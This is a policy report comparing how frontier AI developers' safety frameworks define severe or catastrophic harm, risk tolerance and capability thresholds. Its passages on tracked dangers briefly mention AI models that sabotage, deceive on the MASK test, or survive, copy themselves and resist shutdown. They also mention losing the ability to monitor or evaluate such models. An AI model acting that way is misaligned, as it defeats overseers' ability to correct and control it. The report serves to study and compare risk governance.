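# Defining "severe risk" in frontier AI safety frameworks

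## What is a frontier safety framework, and what does "severe risk" do in it?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will check its most capable models for the gravest dangers and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" models are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Most developers focus on three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with serious cyberattacks, and models that can act, or do AI research, with little human involvement. A few add others, such as large-scale unlawful discrimination (NVIDIA) and child sexual exploitation (Cohere).

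Companies give these documents different names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework and xAI a Risk Management Framework. This report calls them all frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version later that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve as of December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

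Frontier AI companies already have general risk policies, but they address a handful of dangers in a separate framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, explains why in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. It reserves frameworks for risks that AI makes worse than existing tools do, that could hurt people on a large scale, that have a credible path to happening, and that could happen too quickly or be too permanent for anyone to correct course. The Forum concedes that developers share no standard numerical definition of scale, but it refers to severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.

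The terms "severe" and "catastrophic" determine which dangers a framework covers and how dangerous a model must be before the developer has to act.

### The Seoul commitments

Most of the frameworks trace back to a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company also committed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds.

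How strong this promise is depends on the words "severe" and "intolerable", and the commitments define neither. It also depends on who decides that a risk is intolerable. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, took this to be the company itself. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that the thresholds had no agreed common and precise definition.

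The signatories accepted some constraints on their choice. They promised to explain how they set their thresholds, to give specific examples of intolerable situations, and to take input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. A footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A company that kept to all this conscientiously would do much to define the words. But none of these constraints sets a minimum, so a company that drew its line at a hundred deaths and one that drew it at a hundred thousand could both comply.

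The signatories justified this latitude by citing the evolving state of the science. They reserved the right to change their approach and promised to explain any changes publicly. The Frontier Model Forum argues that nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the historical failure rates of components, whereas AI developers have no such record of AI-assisted attacks and must rely on expert judgement. At the close of the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A year and a half later, METR still found no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

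The commitments are voluntary, although the EU and California have since written frameworks into law. Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, shows that eight of the twenty had not produced a framework for severe AI risks by December 2025. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing of the kind. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

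### The if-then promise

The core of a framework is a conditional commitment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which a developer commits to adding stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy CBRN weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the advantage of this form is that developers need not build expensive safeguards against abilities that no model yet has, but have already set the trigger for adding them.

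Meeting the "if" condition does not normally stop a release. The developer first checks whether the model has the dangerous ability. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, then decides whether the model is safe enough to deploy or train further, and halts only if it is not. For example, under its framework, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, and must pause further development of the model if it cannot reach the required level of security. OpenAI ties the timing of safeguards to the level of ability. At its "High" level, safeguards must be in place before deployment. At its graver "Critical" level, they must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

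### From a harm to a decision

Between the words "severe harm" and a model on sale there are seven steps, though companies label and group them differently.

1. The developer names a harm that it wants to prevent, such as mass death from a biological weapon.
2. It writes threat scenarios: who might cause the harm, by what route, and where along that route a model would be useful.
3. From the scenarios it derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make a scenario realistic. Amazon's for CBRN is a model whose instruction would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.
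4. It evaluates the model. Testers may use sets of exam-like questions, have experts try to coax dangerous answers out of it, or compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. The difference between those two groups is the model's uplift.
5. Someone makes a determination, a recorded judgement that the model has or has not reached the threshold. The evidence is often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers in 2025 could not rule out that a new model had crossed a line, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.
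6. The developer applies safeguards. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what users do, limit who gets access, or guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy.
7. Someone decides whether to release the model, hold it back or stop developing it. At OpenAI this is the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, who may also accept whatever risk is left.

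Each step depends on the one before, so a gap in the first step affects all the others. Suppose the only sentence on biology in a company's framework says that the company will not release a model that poses a severe biological risk until it has strong safeguards in place. Two employees have to apply this sentence to a new model. Ana takes "severe" to mean more than 50 deaths, and Ben takes it to mean more than 1,000. Both numbers are reasonable. California's law on frontier AI uses more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in its definition of catastrophic risk, and the UK's National Risk Register classes an event with more than 1,000 fatalities as catastrophic.

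In Ana's threat scenario, someone poisons a crowd with a known toxin, which does not spread from person to person. A model therefore reaches her capability threshold if it lets someone with little training make the toxin. In her trial, novices with the model succeed far more often than novices without it. She records that the model has reached the threshold, and the company holds the release until the safeguards are ready.

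Ben estimates that such a poisoning would kill fewer than 1,000 people, so he leaves it out. His scenario is an outbreak of a contagious disease, and a model reaches his threshold if it lets a novice produce a germ that spreads. His trial shows that the model gives little help with this. He records that the model is below the threshold, and the company releases it unchanged.

Both employees have obeyed the same sentence in judging the same model, and no outsider could show from the framework that either broke it. Worse, if nobody sets the number before the test results come in, the company can pick whichever reading suits its launch date.

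Precision later in the chain helps less than one might expect. In the version of its framework that METR surveyed, xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. Anyone with the benchmark can check whether a system meets that threshold, and most frameworks have nothing as easy to check. But whether 1 in 20 is strict or lax depends on how much harm the answers could do, which is the question at the first step of the chain.

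### Severity, probability and the risk that remains

A risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, so defining the harm precisely is not enough. Severity is how bad an event would be, measured in deaths, injuries or money. Probability is how likely the event is over a stated period. Multiplying the two can hide important differences. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people and a 1 in 10 yearly chance of an event that kills one person both average 0.1 deaths a year, but few people would prepare for them in the same way.

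Risk tolerance is the most risk that a developer will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer should state it as a severity and a probability, such as "no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an event that kills 1,000 people". When they graded the twelve frameworks, every company scored below 25% on this criterion. They acknowledge that the grades involve judgement, and the grades cover only what companies have written down, but other reviewers describe the same gap. Bengio and colleagues observe that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation or nuclear power. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls developers' risk thresholds "often implicit", meaning that outsiders have to infer them from what a company does, such as delaying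 a launch. Stelling and colleagues also argue that writing the tolerance down lets everyone see when a company loosens it.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Suppose an unprotected model would create a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of that same event, and refusals and monitoring cut this tenfold, leaving a residual risk of 1 in 10,000. A developer with the tolerance above would have to hold the model back because the risk is still ten times too high, while a developer that tolerates 1 in 1,000 could release it. A developer that has promised only to reduce severe risk to an "acceptable" level could either release the model or hold it back.

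Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. If the yearly risk is already 1 in 1,000 and a new model would raise it to 1.1 in 1,000, the marginal risk is 1 in 10,000. This measure is appealing because withholding a model does little good if people can already download an equally dangerous one for free. The Frontier Model Forum calls the measure's weakness "risk creep". Ten releases in a row could each add 1 in 10,000 and together double the original risk, without any one developer appearing to add much. The alternative is a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI uses to assess how much biological help a model gives. A fixed baseline does not drift, but the Forum worries that it may hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on.

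### What the twelve frameworks have in common

METR's December 2025 survey broke the frameworks into nine components and recorded which companies had each.

| Component | What it covers | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
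| Deployment mitigations | Safeguards against misuse of the model's dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the developer will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the developer will stop work on a model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing hard enough not to underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When, and how often, the developer tests | 9 |
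| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updates | How the developer will revise the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies describe safeguards, oversight and a way to revise their framework. The components that depend most directly on severe risk are less common. By METR's count, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have conditions for halting both deployment and development, five have conditions for halting only one of them, and Cohere has no halting conditions.

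These counts show whether a component is present but little about how strong it is. Microsoft commits to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. METR also credits Google DeepMind with both halting commitments, but the passages it quotes list examples of when a model's risk would be acceptable, so readers must infer the commitment to halt.

Some of the frameworks have changed since METR's survey, which covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, but that these sometimes still lack quantitative thresholds and clear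 decision authority.

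## How much harm counts as severe or catastrophic in the published frameworks?

OpenAI and xAI have used numbers of deaths and sums of money to define the harm they want to prevent, while Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic describe it in words. All five companies have revised or supplemented their documents since METR's survey, so each definition below comes with its date.

### Definitions with numbers

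Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), a harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, would meet this threshold, but most terrorist attacks, industrial accidents and cyberattacks on record would not. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave the same sum of money but put the human toll at only "many individuals".

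OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, gives the low figure. It also uses the term "severe harm", but includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least 200 billion, the two documents differ by a factor of at least 40 for deaths and 200 for money.

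OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ. It explains that the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's own evolving practice, while the newer document covers baseline legal requirements. When it published the newer document on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Having different definitions makes some sense, because a law can make a company examine smaller disasters without making it rank them among the worst. But whether 500 deaths would count as "severe harm" at OpenAI depends on which document is being applied.

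xAI tied its numbers to particular causes. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August 2025, the company focused on requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The damage had to come from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. xAI called such disasters "catastrophic malicious use events".

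xAI has since changed the document's name and contents. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December 2025, covers malicious use and loss of control, and its scope "includes, but is not limited to" catastrophic risk as California's law defines it. The law's thresholds are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. xAI therefore has to consider whatever the law covers and may consider more. A later version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June 2026, sorts model behaviours into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. The figure of 100 deaths comes from the August 2025 text and is safer to cite with that date than as xAI's current rule.

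### Definitions in words

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels as its main capability thresholds. At these levels, a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, adds a glossary that defines terms such as "safety case" and "external deployment", but not "severe".

That omission matters more in the same version because Google DeepMind added a lower set of thresholds for harm that is "significant but not severe", without defining "significant" either. For CBRN weapons, the higher and lower thresholds both concern help to people with low to medium resources, and differ in little except the size of the harm. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI criticises this and asks the company to explain the difference in practice, but welcomes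 the lower thresholds because they prompt the company to act before a risk becomes severe.

If a model would help a small group kill 300 people with a toxin, Google DeepMind's obligations depend on how it classifies that harm. If it considers the harm severe, it must produce a safety case, a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. If it considers the harm significant, it must assess the residual risk but need not write a safety case. If it considers the harm less than significant, the model has reached no CBRN threshold and its risk in that area is acceptable by default. The company concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

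Meta lists the outcomes it wants to prevent instead of setting a size of harm. There are eight in version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company announced on 8 April 2026 in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). An outcome must meet four criteria to get on the list:

- **Plausible.** Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
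- **Catastrophic.** The effects would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring the outcome about today, at that scale or cost, without general-purpose AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the effects at once, or could do nothing feasible to repair them.

Three of the eight outcomes concern cyberattacks and fraud, and all three involve "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". Significant financial loss is a low threshold for a catastrophe. Meta's examples include criminals who hold a company to ransom or steal its critical intellectual property, which might ruin one firm without harming anyone else.

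Meta defines its three chemical and biological outcomes without mentioning victims. The mildest is the spread of known "medium-impact" weapons to people with low or moderate skill. The last two outcomes are the loss of Meta's ability to evaluate an AI system before deployment and the loss of its ability to monitor one in operation. Neither is itself a harm, but Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. It argues that nobody can foresee all the ways this might happen, whereas a company can test whether its means of control still work. That is a good reason not to count deaths for loss of control, but it does not apply to cyberattacks, where Meta refers to casualties and losses without specifying their size.

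### Anthropic's plain-meaning footnote

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In its first footnote, the company explains that "catastrophic risk" refers "generally" to the gravest harms that advanced AI could cause, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic uses the term "in its plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition", and addresses laws such as California's in separate compliance documents.

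In law, the "plain meaning" of a word is the sense an ordinary reader would give it. The footnote narrows that sense, because its two examples are far graver than a disaster that kills 50 people. But neither example marks a boundary, because the footnote uses the words "generally" and "such as". An ordinary reader would call human extinction catastrophic, but not a single fatal accident, and would have no rule for an attack that kills 5,000. Anthropic assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, so that person decides doubtful cases.

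Anthropic says it keeps the law out of its policy so that the policy can concentrate on its most central measures instead of growing to address every obligation. This reason has some merit, because a limit of 50 casualties would require staff to spend time on many smaller dangers, and the policy's meaning would shift whenever a legislature amended the number. But Anthropic could still choose its own figure. It does offer a comparison for novel chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-2 threshold concerns those that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19", a pandemic that killed millions.

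The threshold for non-novel weapons, CB-1, has no such comparison. It covers models that significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". This is hard to reconcile with the footnote. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway used a known chemical weapon and killed more than a dozen people, but it did not destabilise any global system. The text could mean that CB-1 concerns only the worst known agents, such as a contagious virus, or that "catastrophic" has a milder sense there.

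Anthropic's other two thresholds do not depend on a death toll. One concerns AI systems whose sabotage could make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The other concerns automated research fast enough to threaten international security or upset the global balance of power.

### The other seven frameworks

METR's list also includes Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, stresses flexibility. The company expects to revise its processes significantly and plans to add better evaluation methods as these mature. Amazon's CBRN threshold concerns help to non-experts and doesn't specify a number of victims. Readers have to infer the size of the harm from the type of weapon, and a crude chemical device and a contagious disease could cause enormously different amounts of harm.

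METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere stress domain-specific risks. For some of these, such as discrimination and child sexual exploitation, a death toll would be the wrong measure. NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver have no capability thresholds that a precise definition of severe harm could inform. G42 and Magic do have thresholds, but G42's halting conditions depend on the level of its safeguards, so the amount of harm matters only in choosing that level.

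### The definitions side by side

The table covers the five developers whose definitions can be compared most directly. OpenAI and xAI appear twice because each has published two definitions.

| Developer and version | Term used | Deaths | Money | Other conditions | Probability stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical, cyber, or AI self-improvement | No |
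| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Severe harm | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | Single incident; model contributes materially | Only "foreseeable and material" |
| xAI (August 2025) | Catastrophic malicious use event | More than 100 killed | Over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | Only "foreseeable and non-trivial" |
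| xAI (December 2025) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, as in California's law | More than $1 billion | Scope not limited to the law's definition | Only "foreseeable and material", from the law |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Severe harm; significant harm | None | None | For misuse, compared with a world without generative AI | Only "heightened risk" |
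| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Catastrophic outcome | "Large-scale casualties", for cyber | "Significant financial loss", for cyber | Plausible, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Catastrophic risk | None; COVID-19 comparison for novel weapons | None | Plain meaning | No |

### Which dangers count

A harm large enough to count as severe or catastrophic can still fall outside a framework if the developer has not included its cause. The next table shows the categories of dangerous abilities that each developer tracks.

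| Danger | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Yes, threat models still in development | Yes | No | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manipulation of people | No | Exploratory | Exploratory | No | No |
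| Loss of control, or sabotage by a model | No | Yes, mostly exploratory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes |

The gap at Anthropic is the most striking, since the other developers all treat cyberattacks as a central danger. The Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic defines its gravest concerns, has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, even for a model that could help someone shut down a power grid. Anthropic does cover cyber offence in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for California's law and which rates models' capabilities in tiers. The Responsible Scaling Policy also lets the company discuss further threats in its regular risk reports.

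Several frameworks leave out nuclear weapons for a more practical reason. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains that building a nuclear bomb requires classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. The framework names nuclear and radiological threats, but OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical ones.

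### Injuries and repeated attacks

Suppose a poisoning kills 10 people and blinds 500. California's definition, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so the total of 510 is well above its threshold of 50. Under xAI's August 2025 wording, only the 10 deaths count, and the case falls short unless the damage exceeds $1 billion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats grave injury as equivalent to death, but 510 victims are far fewer than the "thousands" it requires. OpenAI's own figure in the Frontier Governance Framework counts only deaths, but the company also commits there to covering catastrophic risk as California defines it, which would include the injuries. For cyberattacks, Meta uses the word "casualties", which normally includes the wounded.

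Whether harms from separate events are counted together matters just as much for cybercrime. If criminals used a model to attack 400 hospitals over a year, and each attack caused one death and $5 million in losses, the total would be 400 deaths and $2 billion in losses. No single attack would come near the figures in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so the result would depend on whether the whole campaign counted as one incident. The Preparedness Framework's figures have no single-incident condition, but this campaign would be too small to meet them.

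Meta's position is harder to work out because it does not explain how mass fraud, one of its eight outcomes, meets its fourth criterion. That criterion excludes harms that unfold gradually and that people can repair, which Meta leaves to other safety processes. But mass fraud includes long-running scams in which criminals groom victims before taking their money, and losses from such scams build up one victim at a time. Meta presumably considers these losses beyond remedy once the money has gone.

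### How likely the harm must be

None of these definitions includes a numerical probability. Phrases such as "foreseeable and material" and "foreseeable and non-trivial" exclude fanciful scenarios but do not distinguish a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance. Meta asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which depends more on the model's share in causing the harm than on how likely anyone is to attempt it.

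Google DeepMind's framework comes closer to combining severity and probability, but gives no figure for either. Its CBRN and cyber thresholds refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". If expected harm means severity times probability, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that kills 100,000 people gives 100 expected deaths. This case surely qualifies if "severe scale" describes the event, but if the phrase describes the expected harm, it qualifies only if 100 deaths count as severe.

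xAI did publish numerical rates, but they measure something else. Besides its limit of 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions, the company aimed for a model to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). These are frequencies of behaviour in a test. To turn them into a probability of 100 deaths, xAI would also need to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, and how often an answer would lead to a successful attack.

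OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it currently estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless it adds enough safeguards. It gives no number for an acceptable level, so outsiders cannot compare its estimates with a limit.

### An attack that kills 60 people

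Suppose attackers use a frontier model to find flaws in the control systems of a regional power grid and write code that exploits them. People choose the target and direct the attack. The blackout lasts several winter days, 60 people die, and equipment damage and other losses total $2 billion. Frameworks are about future risk, so each developer would ask whether a model able to give this help would pose the kind of risk its framework covers.

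The attack would count under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, provided that the model's contribution was material, because it is a single incident and exceeds both figures. The harm is not severe under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where even the lowest reading of the figures is more than 30 times the number of deaths and more than 100 times the financial loss.

A cyberattack on a power grid that causes sixty deaths and $2 billion in damage probably qualifies under xAI's August 2025 wording. The deaths are too few, but the damage is enough on its own, and a power grid is critical infrastructure. The attack might not count as "cyberterrorist", though, if the gang behind it only wanted a ransom.

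xAI's December 2025 text gives a less certain answer, even though its figure for deaths is lower. California's law counts a cyberattack only when the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, and here people were in charge. The attack would fall outside the law's definition despite exceeding both of its figures. xAI could still include it, since the company's scope is "not limited to" that definition.

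Meta would probably have to treat the attack as a catastrophic outcome, because $2 billion is a "significant financial loss" on any ordinary reading, whether or not 60 deaths are "large-scale casualties". Meta could object that the effects were not devastating enough to meet its general criterion, or that the attackers could have done the same at similar cost without AI.

Anthropic almost certainly would not call this attack a catastrophic risk under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The attack threatens neither human survival nor the stability of global systems, and the policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic would have to consider the attack under its compliance framework instead.

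Nobody outside Google DeepMind can classify the attack under version 3.1. If the company considers 60 deaths and $2 billion severe, a model that makes such attacks more likely could reach its cyber threshold. If it considers them significant but not severe, no threshold applies, because the company has set lower thresholds for CBRN weapons and stealthy models but not for cyberattacks.

Small changes to the facts would reverse some of these answers. If the blackout also left 3,000 people with grave injuries, the harm would count as severe under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If the attack caused $900 million in damage instead of $2 billion, with the same number of deaths, it would no longer meet xAI's August 2025 figures.

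## How is a definition of harm turned into a threshold a model can cross?

Most developers measure a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do or help someone else do, because they can't count an attack's victims in time to prevent it.

### Why developers test capabilities

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares capability thresholds with three alternatives.

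| Kind of threshold | What the developer limits | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The probability and size of a harm | Closest to the harm itself | Very hard to estimate for AI |
| Outcome | A model's contribution to a specific catastrophe | Connects the model to a real-world harm | Realistic scenarios are hard to write and test |
| Capability | A dangerous ability | Easier to measure than risk | Leaves out how people will use the model |
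| Compute | The computing power that goes into training | Easy to measure | Small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless |

The Forum thinks AI developers cannot yet estimate risk reliably because they lack the failure data that aviation regulators have. It calls capability thresholds an effective compromise.

The compromise leaves out how many groups try to make a weapon. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises a small group's chance of making a biological weapon from 1% to 2%. If two groups a year try, the model adds about one successful attempt every 50 years. If 200 groups try, it adds two a year. The trial would give the same result in both cases, because it measures only what people can do with the model.

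The need to measure also affects which dangers get a threshold. OpenAI gives "tracked" status only to dangers that meet five criteria, including that tests can "closely track the potential for the severe harm". It puts some others in a research category with no High or Critical level. One of these is a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown, which OpenAI accepts could contribute to severe harm.

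### From a feared outcome to a test

A biological attack that kills thousands of people would be a severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Analysts first turn this outcome into a threat scenario. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), they can start from the catastrophe and ask how a model might help cause it, or start from something models do well and ask how people might misuse it. They consult specialists, study earlier technologies and run tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a hypothetical attack. The resulting scenario might involve a small group with some scientific education, access to a laboratory and a plan to use a known disease.

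Next, the analysts look for the tasks that stop such groups today. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists five model abilities that would matter: judging ideas for a weapon, helping to get materials and equipment, helping with design and troubleshooting, helping to release the weapon, and carrying out biological research without human help. If groups mostly fail because they cannot work out why their experiments go wrong, troubleshooting is the ability to worry about.

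The developer then writes a sentence that covers this ability and similar ones. The Forum finds that its members use slight variations of one criterion, whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" here means help they would not have had with the tools available in 2021.

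Finally, the developer chooses tests. The Forum recommends benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with known answers, to check whether a model has dangerous knowledge or can do research alone. It recommends sessions with biosafety experts to check whether a model can produce ideas for a weapon, and trials that measure uplift to check whether it can help with troubleshooting.

The threshold a developer writes does not include the number of victims used to define severe harm. OpenAI's High threshold, for example, covers "known biological or chemical threats" without specifying how many people they could kill. The definition of severe harm guided OpenAI's choice of scenario, but a tester cannot apply it to a model's answers.

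The Forum wants crossing such a threshold mainly to prompt further risk assessment or stronger safeguards. It doesn't treat the crossing as proof that a catastrophe is likely, because someone with a model's advice would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials.

### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). The table separates what a tester could check from what someone at the company has to decide.

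| Threshold | Wording | What a tester can check | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | "significantly help" | Whether people do better with the model than without it | How much better, and compared with which tools |
| CB-1 | "basic technical backgrounds" | Whether participants have, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Whether a physicist and a microbiologist count equally |
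| CB-1 | "create/obtain and deploy" | Performance on harmless versions of some steps | Whether success at those steps means success at all of them |
| CB-1 | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Very little | How much damage, and how likely it must be |
| CB-2 | "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise | How the model's work compares with a specialist's | How close the match must be |
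| CB-2 | "well-resourced team" | A budget in the millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | Which teams are realistic attackers |
| CB-2 | "otherwise" | What a team could do with the best AI models of 2023 | How to reconstruct that situation years later |
| CB-2 | "potential for catastrophic harm" | Very little | Whether the consequences could match those of COVID-19 |

Anthropic's footnotes to CB-2 give the budget, the team, the 2023 baseline and the COVID-19 comparison. Another footnote explains that the "small number" of world-leading specialists the model would replace means, for example, hundreds. CB-1 has no such footnotes. In its 2025 threshold for novices, Anthropic did set a baseline, the online resources of 2023, and assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year.

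Suppose novices need eight months to finish a task with a search engine but only four with a new model. That might be significant help. But the new model might save them only a week compared with the free models that anyone can download in 2026. Anthropic could reasonably choose either comparison under the current wording of CB-1.

CB-2 is more precise than CB-1 but harder to test. To test CB-1, a developer can give science graduates a harmless organism and watch them work. A complete test of CB-2 would require a well-funded team to design, produce and spread a new weapon, which no responsible company would attempt. Anthropic therefore has to rely on partial tasks and on specialists' opinions of the model's work. CB-2 also gives no success rate, and the ordinary meaning of "could" covers both a team that would succeed once in 50 attempts and one that would succeed nine times in ten.

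### OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cyberattacks

OpenAI has applied the thresholds in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, to its recent models, but these thresholds may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework.

OpenAI places a model at the High level for cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The model could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with fairly good defences, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws. OpenAI introduces these two examples with the word "including", so a model could also reach High in some other way.

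A model can reach the Critical threshold in two ways. The first is to find and exploit zero-day flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about. It must do this "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", and the exploits must be "of all severity levels". The second is to devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal.

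Parts of this threshold are easier to check than anything in the thresholds for biology. Testers can see whether an exploit works and log each time a person steps in, and a software maker can confirm whether it knew about a flaw. But OpenAI does not specify the quantities. Suppose testers aim a model at 40 well-defended systems and it breaks into six, after a person has restarted it twice. Whether six counts as "many" might depend on whether they include the most widely used operating systems or are obscure products. A restart may or may not count as human intervention. If all six flaws are serious, someone has to decide whether "all severity levels" means the model must also find minor ones.

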